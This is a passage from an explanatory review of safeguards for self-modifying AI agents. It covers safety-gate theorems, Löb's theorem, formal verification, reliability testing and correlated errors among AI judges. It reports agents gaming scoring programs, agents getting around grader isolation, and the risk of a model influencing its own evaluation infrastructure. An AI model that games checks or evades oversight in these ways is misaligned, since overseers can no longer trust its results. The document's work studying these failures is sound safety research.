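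| Proposals | δ for each proposal | Safe changes accepted, at most | Total of tₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87.2 |

Making ten thousand times as many proposals yields only about nine times as many accepted changes. The accepted changes are counted as safe but may not be useful, so the real improvement could be even smaller.

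### Ways round the theorem

Scrivens proves that a different kind of gate can meet both conditions. It starts from a version that somebody has verified to be safe with some margin *m*. If moving the weights by one unit can use up at most *L* of that margin, every version within a distance *m*/*L* must still be safe. For example, with a margin of 10 and an *L* of 2, the gate could accept any change that stays within 5 units of the verified version. This answers the version problem because the evidence for the verified version still holds after a change that small.

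But the gate always measures from the same verified version. It can meet the second condition by accepting changes forever, even though the system never moves more than 5 units from that version. To go further, somebody has to verify a new starting point.

The region within 5 units contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which the main theorem's overlap assumption rules out. Both results can hold only because the two gates use different information. A classifier that could measure the same distance would also fall outside the theorem, so the proof doesn't show that classification itself is the problem.

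Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, by changing 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe as long as it did not make the model twice as bad at predicting text. The gate accepted 50 changes, all safe, and rejected 92 other safe ones and eight unsafe ones. The guarantee depends on the value of *L*, which Scrivens estimated from random probes with a safety factor of five. The formula allowed a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, which was half the size of the starting parameters and as far as the probes reached. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within 97, the estimate would not hold at that distance.

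Scrivens lists other exceptions to the impossibility result. Some very slowly falling error rates, such as 1/(n ln² n), can satisfy both conditions, although the limits in the table still apply. The theorem may not cover changes chosen from a discrete set, such as edits to program code. It doesn't apply if the builder restricts changes in advance to a region where safe and unsafe changes don't overlap.

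The paper is a single-author preprint, and much of its experimental support is in a companion paper. Scrivens says the main inequality is standard and the proof is short. The new part is how the paper frames the problem. The theorem's relevance to a real system depends on whether its assumptions fit, and they mostly don't fit the agents above that edit their own code. The 63% calculation needs far fewer assumptions and still shows why a gate with a constant error rate becomes less reassuring as changes accumulate.

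### Putting the grading out of reach

Zhang and colleagues suggest building an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Ganesan's Infinity Machine has a similar fixed part, the kernel, which holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget and gate. Its prompts, tools, skills and saved lessons are in an editable part, which he calls the genome. The kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on an agent's account of them, which protects against the kind of failure seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

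The gate rejects any change that alters even one byte of a kernel file or touches more than 12 files. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks and accepts it only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is no more than 1.5 times that of the current version. If a score improves by more than 0.3, a person has to review the change, because such a large gain may mean the scoring has gone wrong.

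The gate has evaluated only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The new version scored 0.944 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old version, and matched it on the other set. The gate rejected the change because the new version cost 2.02 times as much. We can learn almost nothing from one rejection about how many bad changes the gate would accept.

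The small losses it allows could also add up. If each new version becomes the standard for the next, ten accepted changes could each lower a score by 0.03 and together lower it by 0.3. Comparing every candidate with the original version as well would reveal the total drop.

Keeping the grading fixed also preserves its mistakes, including those in the two verifiers (programs that judge the answers) that Ganesan left exploitable for a full iteration. Of the 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight owed their gain wholly or partly to a scoring program that he later corrected. In a task that involved searching telescope data for planets, the scoring program went through at least five versions. One agent submitted 240 supposed sightings, each of a planet passing its star only once, after noting that the rules didn't limit the number of such sightings.

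A person therefore has to keep repairing the fixed part, and each repair raises the version problem again for the scores that part produced. Ganesan considers his manual changes decisive for several results, but his gate does not review the changes he makes to the kernel.

Isolating a grader from the agents it evaluates is harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues isolated theirs, but the agents still found ways around the barrier, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

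### Separate judges, blind checks and rollback

Separating the proposer from the judge removes the simplest way to cheat, which is for an agent to approve its own change. In the Infinity Machine, an agent that proposes a change must also predict what the change will fix, and the kernel compares the prediction with the results. But Ganesan wrote the kernel and the verifiers with help from Claude, and the agents that propose changes are also Claude models. The proposing and judging components could therefore share a mistaken assumption, even though they are separate.

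Blind re-checks make it harder to tailor a change to a known test. The Infinity Machine's agents see a public score, but a private score determines the result. This works well when the private score uses hidden data, such as later telescope observations. But for problems with an exact verifier, the private score comes from running the same verifier again in a fresh sandbox, so a fault in the verifier affects both scores.

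A blind check can miss a faulty score, as it did with the reversed range in the sorting-network task. Hidden tests also become less independent with repeated use. If a system tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that pass, some will pass by luck, even though no agent has seen the questions.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, limits how long a bad change stays in use. Both the Infinity Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep a history that makes rollback possible, but somebody has to notice the problem, work out which version was the last good one, and restore everything that changed. If one of the robot agents went back to an earlier program but kept its library, it would still have any mistakes saved there.

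Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. They add that an error in judging success can reinforce a faulty action, which the robot then repeats on real hardware.

The purchasing agent's builder could use all of these methods at modest cost. The builder could move the cap and the payment log to an account the agent cannot write to, and the bookkeeper could compare the log with the bank statement without telling the agent which payments she will check. The builder could also keep a copy of every version of the agent, including its memory. If a bad patch still got through, restoring last week's version would take minutes, but the office would owe its suppliers for whatever the agent had ordered in the meantime.

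## Can proof or testing show that a safeguard is sound?

The purchasing agent's builder would rather learn that a patch is unsafe before installing it than restore last week's version afterwards. A proof can cover every possible case, but it applies to a mathematical description of the agent, whereas a test runs the agent itself in only the cases that somebody tries. The agent writes its own patches and can also write some of the proofs, but logic prevents it from proving that its own reasoning is sound.

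### Gödel, Löb and self-trust

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a program to check every proof. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system T that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

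Write □φ for "T proves φ", ⊥ for a contradiction, and ⊢ for "proves". The theorem is then

if T is consistent, T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true, so it expresses trust in T's proofs of φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove this formula only if it can already prove φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

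Löb's proof assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves "□ψ → φ", because the two are equivalent. It also proves □ψ, because a proof of ψ is something T can check. Together these give a proof of φ. T can follow this argument itself, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. T trusts itself about φ, so it can go from □φ to φ. Therefore T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
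3. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can check that proof, so T ⊢ □ψ.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give T ⊢ φ.

The argument assumes little about T, so it also applies outside mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express sentences like ψ, and proposes two logics that don't.

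### An agent that demands proof of its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AI systems that build their own successors. It calls an agent "tiling" if the agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like a tile. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of formalising such an agent.

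An agent usually can't predict in detail what a useful successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean principle, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The agent must therefore rely on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

1. The current agent, A1, takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. Installing a successor is an action too.
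2. The proposed successor, A2, is a better planner but follows the same rule. It takes an action *b* only if T proves safe(*b*).
3. A1 cannot list A2's future actions, so all it knows is that if A2 does *b*, then □safe(*b*).
4. To conclude that A2 is safe, A1 must get from □safe(*b*) to safe(*b*) for every *b* that A2 might do. In other words, T must prove □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*) for each of them.
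5. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only for actions that it already proves safe. A1 would have to check all of A2's possible actions one by one, which step 3 ruled out.

A1 therefore rejects A2, even though both apply the same standard. In this setting, A1 would also reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason. Giving T a general axiom that its own proofs are trustworthy would be much worse, because T could then prove that every action is safe, including emptying the office's bank account.

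### Ways round the obstacle

One reply is to let each agent accept only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own. If A1 uses T plus an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But each agent then needs a stronger system than its successor, so the extra axioms are gradually used up. An agent that started with 100 and used one per change would run out in about two weeks at Hope's rate of nearly seven changes a day.

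*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The new version could then reason in its own way, but its actions would still have to satisfy the old rule. The paper also offers a solution in which agents reason about what they are entitled to assert, a weaker notion than truth.

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* has the agent compare its successor with itself. Agent X accepts a successor Y only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, where "losing" might mean overspending. X accepts itself under this rule because it obviously can't lose sooner than itself. Suppose X can't lose in its first step and everything PA proves is true. Then no successor X accepts can lose in its first step either. X therefore can't lose within two steps, so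 neither can its successor, and so on for any number of steps.

This argument holds only if what PA proves is true, which X can't prove in PA but a human reader can reasonably accept. The rule also depends on how losing is defined. If invoiced orders don't count as spending in the first version, every successor can keep placing them.

Other replies do not require certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch some results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Their first theorem states that if outcomes depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They find this unsatisfying because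 a single calculation makes every decision, so there is no later agent to trust.

Their next theorem covers agents that make decisions one at a time, but it assumes that those decisions already fit together well. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for a better one. Even a satisfactory theorem of this kind would show only that an agent would not choose to change itself, and such an agent would also keep a faulty spending cap.

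*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices count as rational if no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. An algorithm that meets this condition, called a logical inductor, comes to treat its future probabilities as more reliable than its current ones, while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference.

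*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that self-trust requires more than expecting one's probabilities to stay the same on average. A reasoner could give a claim a probability of 50%, expect its future probability to average 50%, and still expect to become certain of the claim if it is false and to reject it if it is true. Self-trust rules this out because the reasoner expects its later conclusions to be accurate.

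Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently and does not make decisions, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes. A guarantee about a purchasing agent's eventual beliefs does not rule out a ruinous order tomorrow. Probabilistic trust also leaves a small risk with each change, and these risks add up.

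### What the theorems leave open

Löb's theorem limits what a theory T can prove about itself, but it doesn't stop someone using a stronger theory from proving that a system based on T works correctly. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so that must still be taken on trust, but an inconsistency in arithmetic is hardly ever the reason a real safeguard fails.

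Many safeguards are unaffected by the theorem. The spending cap, for example, is a few lines of arithmetic and involves no claims about proofs, so the agent can prove facts about it in T just as a person could. The obstacle arises only when the agent must trust T's proofs in general, as A1 must when it judges A2.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes much further, arguing that Gödel's theorem and Rice's theorem make it impossible to verify a general AI system once and for all. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies related mathematics to a verifier that accepts or rejects self-modifications.

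Such a verifier can't always be right. Suppose somebody writes a patch containing a copy of the verifier, which the patch runs on itself. The patch overspends if the verifier finds it safe and does nothing if the verifier finds it unsafe, so either answer is wrong.

But a gate doesn't have to classify every patch correctly. Wrongly rejecting this one harms nobody. The builder can accept only patches written in a form that simple methods can check and reject the rest unread, though this will also reject some good patches.

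*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also rejects the idea that verification is possible because real computers are finite. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, but that theorem concerns finite structures of every size at once. A particular computer has a fixed size, so checking all its states would eventually finish, although it might take far too long to be useful. The paper's milder conclusion, that nobody can maximise both generality and the ability to certify safety, is easier to accept. The purchasing agent with only 50 possible orders illustrates that trade-off.

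### Proving that code meets its specification

In formal verification, engineers prove that code meets a specification, given assumptions about the hardware, the tools and the environment. They rarely try to show that the logic they use in these proofs is sound.

Such a proof can be short. Let *s* be the day's logged total in dollars, which starts at 0. The cap's code pays an amount *p* only if *s* + *p* ≤ 100, and then replaces *s* with *s* + *p*. So if *s* is at most 100 before a payment, it is at most 100 afterwards. By induction, *s* never goes above 100 for any sequence of payments the agent requests, and no number of tests could cover every such sequence.

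The proof assumes the code handles one payment at a time. Suppose *s* is 60 and two helper agents each order something for $40 at the same moment. Both checks pass because 60 + 40 ≤ 100, both payments go through, and both helpers set *s* to 100. The office has spent $140, but the log shows a total of $100. The proof is valid, but its assumption was false in this case.

Similar faults also occur in software that experts have verified. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) reports that in 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found over a dozen bugs in three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The three projects concern programs that keep data consistent across several computers. The paper places the bugs in the projects' formal specifications and proofs, not in the original protocols that the projects set out to verify.

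A buyer who took "formally verified" to mean free of bugs would have been wrong about all three systems, which had a dozen bugs between them. That is not necessarily a bad record, since similar unverified systems may have many more.

Formal proof is particularly useful for safeguards that an AI system writes for itself, because a program can check the proof mechanically, whoever wrote it. A reviewer wouldn't have to trust the system's reasoning, but would still have to read the specification and assumptions and decide whether they describe the setting where the safeguard will be used.

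### Proofs about the physical world

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to extend formal proof to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Their plan needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of what counts as harm, and a verifier that proves the AI system's actions are acceptable within the model.

Critics object that the proof would apply to the model, and that the most serious threats are the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, for instance, might require a model of how every possible virus affects the human body, and detailed data about real bodies. A user would also have to know that the machine she is using is the one described in the proof. If she uses an AI system over the internet, she has no direct way to check this.

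*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends the idea of proving safety, but accepts that any proof depends on a model and makes a narrower case. A self-driving car could run on a small operating system core that engineers have already proved free of certain errors. A simple, verified program would then block any manoeuvre that breaks a formal set of rules for responsible driving, even if an unverified AI system proposed it. Ordinary engineering analysis would estimate how often the sensors fail. If everyone else also followed the rules, then apart from freak events, the car would cause an accident only if its sensors were wrong.

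This defence works because it defines a "safe" car as one that doesn't cause accidents, even if a reckless driver can still hit it. Traffic law already supplies much of that definition. The post acknowledges that it adds proof to a problem that was already largely solved, and that other AI risks would first need new definitions of safety. For DNA synthesis, it proposes guaranteeing that the machine screens every order for possible misuse. This is much easier to specify than harmlessness, but it guarantees only that screening happens, and the screening could still miss a dangerous sequence.

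The two sides therefore disagree more about how many important dangers can be specified this narrowly than about what a proof can do. Overspending by card can be specified this way, but the monitor's rule against sending customer records outside the company would first need a formal definition of a customer record.

### The tools that do the checking

A proof checker is a program, and so is the compiler that translates verified source code into machine instructions. Faults in either can undo the proof's guarantee. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* argues that reading a program's source code can't show that the program is safe if the tools that process the code are untrustworthy.

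David A. Wheeler responded by checking a suspect compiler with an independently made one. The independent compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Hidden tampering would show up as a difference, even if the independent compiler had other faults, unless it contained a matching trick.

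The purchasing agent's builder should at least keep the proof checker, like the payment log, where the agent can't edit it.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time it is used, independently of what happened before. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

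(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

In the experiments on separately written programs, passing the 200 acceptance tests set a bound of 1.5% on a program's failure rate. The worst program that Ron and colleagues accepted later failed on about 1.05% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, so its acceptance was not especially surprising.

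To show that the spending cap fails on fewer than one purchase in 10,000, the builder would need 30,000 purchases without a failure. At 20 purchases a day, that would take about four years. A simulator could run them in minutes, but the result would apply only to the version tested, and only if the simulated purchases resembled real ones.

Some safeguards have to meet far stricter targets. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. That means about one failure per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). This chance falls to 5% when *t* ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours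 takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand machines running continuously.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years, on average, to see the first failure.

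They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure per billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Removing the last bug alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

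### Why backups don't shorten the tests

Redundancy seems to let testers establish failure rates too low to measure directly. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs, a rate testers can measure fairly quickly. If the programs fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure per 100 million hours.

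Butler and Finelli object that the result depends entirely on the assumption that the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had already refuted for one set of programs. Without that assumption, the same individual rates are compatible with a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. To narrow the range, testers must measure how often two programs fail together. But the system fails whenever two programs do, so joint failures must be no more frequent than the target failure rate for the whole system. Measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

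Even a very long test can be misleading. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the programs fail independently and estimate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli therefore held that experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but can never confirm one for extremely reliable software. They disliked both of the options they saw, which were to accept a less demanding target or to stop claiming that experiments had shown the target to be met. Backups can still be useful, as the Therac-20's separate circuits were.

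### Tests and real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Engineers call the pattern of real use the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must know this profile accurately, sample from it correctly and reproduce the real environment. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each test passed, and good reason to think the future will resemble the past.

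The builder usually chooses the profile, so the builder's misunderstandings can affect the tests as well as the code. Suppose the purchasing agent passes 30,000 simulated purchases, all by card, but 1% of the office's real orders are on invoice and the cap misses all of them. The tests set an upper bound of one failure in 10,000, which is valid for card purchases, but the true rate across all orders is 100 times higher. AECL's 2,700 hours of use had a similar weakness.

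Random sampling is also a poor model once the agent searches for ways past the cap. The agent may then place most of its orders on invoice, so the office's past orders can't be used to estimate how often the cap will fail.

### Why assurance also needs understanding

Commercial aircraft meet very demanding safety targets, as their record shows, although nobody has tested one for a billion hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is possible because engineers can examine the design as well as the test results. They first check that the requirements would keep the system safe. They then show that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the code fulfils the specification, and that any code not derived from the requirements cannot cause unacceptable harm.

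This work gives reasons to believe that the system contains few or no faults, and testing can build on that belief. Without such reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby say, the best prediction after *n* hours without a failure is an even chance of another *n* hours without one. The same reasoning gives only about a one-in-eleven chance of another 10*n* hours without a failure.

Now suppose that examining the design has made the engineers 95% confident that there are no faults at all. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would survive the first *n* hours, assuming a constant failure rate. The chance of surviving another 10*n* hours is then

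(0.95 + 0.05*x*^11) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*),

which is at least 96% whatever *x* is. By using a result of this kind, a maker can test for 10,000 hours and justify a first year of 100,000 hours in service. Each year of safe operation then supports a larger claim for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a critic's point that early users bear more of the risk, but consider this ethical if even the initial risk is low enough.

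In the worst case, though, the tests raise the engineers' initial confidence by only about one percentage point, from 95% to 96%. If the 95% is based only on the builder's opinion of its own design, the final figure is mostly self-certification, however many hours of testing accompany it. Anyone who relies on the figure needs to know why the builder was so confident and who else has examined those reasons.

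Bloomfield and Rushby think that current machine learning can't provide such reasons. Engineers can explain why a conventional program contains each part and what would happen if that part failed. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and its internal workings are too opaque for anyone to trace why it will behave safely in a new case. They also consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They accept that careful training and testing have some value but don't consider either a substitute for understanding.

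Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI components and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can understand and verify. This is easiest when a guard needs only simple information. A bank limit, for example, can stop a payment whatever its purpose. But a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which may require machine learning. They would then protect that guard with another that is simpler or differently designed, and continue adding layers until the last one uses only conventional engineering.

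The purchasing agent's spending cap can be a conventional guard, because it only has to add up amounts. The monitor is more difficult because, to stop customer records from leaving the company, it must recognise them in ordinary emails, even when the agent has summarised or reworded them. A simple program would miss many of these, so the builder will probably use another AI model.

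## Can one AI model check the safeguards another wrote?

An AI model may write the instructions and tests for the purchasing agent's monitor, and the builder may then ask another model to review them. This costs much less than hiring a person, but the review is useful only if the second model finds mistakes the first one missed.

AI developers already rely on reviews like this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Because that figure covers the whole codebase, it probably includes many of the tests and monitoring programs that will be used to evaluate later models. The typical engineer also merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which leaves less time to read each line. An automated Claude reviewer now checks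 proposed changes for defects before they can be merged.

Claude has also worked on its own tests. According to the *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff used the model extensively to debug its evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could influence the system meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of this kind and had found no evidence of them in the model.

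The second reason is partly circular, because some of the search for such goals presumably ran on infrastructure that the model had helped debug. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model, so Anthropic's own tests were not the only evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz relays commentator Peter Wildeford's complaint that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluation. Even if none of these models has bad intentions, they may share misunderstandings.

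### What independence between models would mean

Two models can differ in their training data, training methods, developers and instructions. A builder can easily document these differences, but they matter only if they lead the models to make different mistakes. For example, two models from different companies might both treat a customer record as a row in a spreadsheet. The first would then write a monitor that misses a customer's details when the agent puts them into a sentence, and the second would approve it.

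Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* models review the same work and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, they provide as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent reviewers. If *r* is 0, all *n* count in full. If *r* is 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33, and adding more can never bring the total above 2, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows.

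### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models on the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13% respectively.

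After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the other leaderboard. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the models come from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

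Random picking is a low baseline for judging shared mistakes, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people would probably choose the same ones. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake. But shared mistakes are a problem for a builder who wants a second opinion, whatever their cause, because the reviewing model will often make the same mistake as the model that wrote the safeguard.

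Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that when AI models wrote programs, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. This may be because a program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. It is therefore hard to say whether reviewers will become more or less independent of authors as models improve.

### Judges that favour similar models

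Earlier research found that AI models tend to prefer their own answers when they act as judges, which is known as self-preference. Some leaderboards deal with this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them.

They first needed a measure of resemblance that didn't simply reward accuracy, since two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, is

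(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four options. They would both be right on 64% of questions by chance and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA score is about 0.28. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

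Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to questions with known solutions, which the judges could not see. The correlation between a judge's scores and its resemblance to the model under test averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

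This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise a related model. A judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer correct if it believes the same answer. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models. In a safeguard review, the model least likely to notice the monitor's faults would then give it the highest marks.

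### How much a panel adds

Asking several AI judges may not avoid the blind spots of one, because the judges can share them. Kohli tested nine models from seven families of related models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

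Unanimity was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. The judges all agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. The panel scored 72.0% overall, barely above its best member's 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge clearly beat it.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected. Human annotators don't judge independently either, but Kohli's figures for them ranged from about 4 to 5.8 effective votes, around twice as many as the models provided.

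Two other papers from 2026 report similar shortfalls. *SynthAVE* used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used them to compare pairs of answers.

| Study | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | about 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 3.5 |

Errors were somewhat less correlated between judges from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, two judges from the same family would be worth about 1.3 votes, and two from different families about 1.5. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the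 family, prompt style or seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

The *SynthAVE* panel did outperform every one of its members, so panels can be worth having. None of these studies measured how well models review safeguards, and a code reviewer can run the code to see what happens, which most of these judges couldn't do. The exact numbers therefore don't carry over to the purchasing agent's monitor, but a builder should not count nine approvals as nine pieces of evidence.

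### Reading the author's explanation first

A reviewer who could have found a fault alone may miss it after reading the author's explanation. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because the first information a person receives pulls later judgements towards it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, identify it as a hazard for companies whose AI agents write their code. The agent submits its changes with an explanation of what they do and why. The human reviewer reads this before or alongside the code, and so tends to check that the code matches the stated intention instead of working out what it does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

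They also describe a slower effect on review quality. Tests and documentation that the agent writes become part of the codebase, which reviewers then use to tell normal changes from strange ones. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, it will gradually become part of the tests that should expose it.

Help Net Security's June 2026 news report on this work, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, presents the anchoring as something reviewers do. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic AI company and say they have not confirmed that either pattern occurs in practice.

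Their analysis concerns human reviewers, but AI reviewers may be open to the same influence. Ganesan's scoring program had its range backwards, and the AI agent that audited it calculated one score as if the range were written the way the author intended. This one case can't show how common the problem is.

A builder can reduce the risk by first giving the reviewer only the requirement and the code, and asking it to describe what the code does. Any difference between that description and the author's is worth investigating. The reviewer will eventually need the author's explanation, since some code looks wrong without it.

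### Automated researchers with human-chosen tests

The best evidence for AI-made safeguards comes from tasks where people had already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

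For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, used each one to train a small model for about half an hour, and sent the results to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combined these measurements with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

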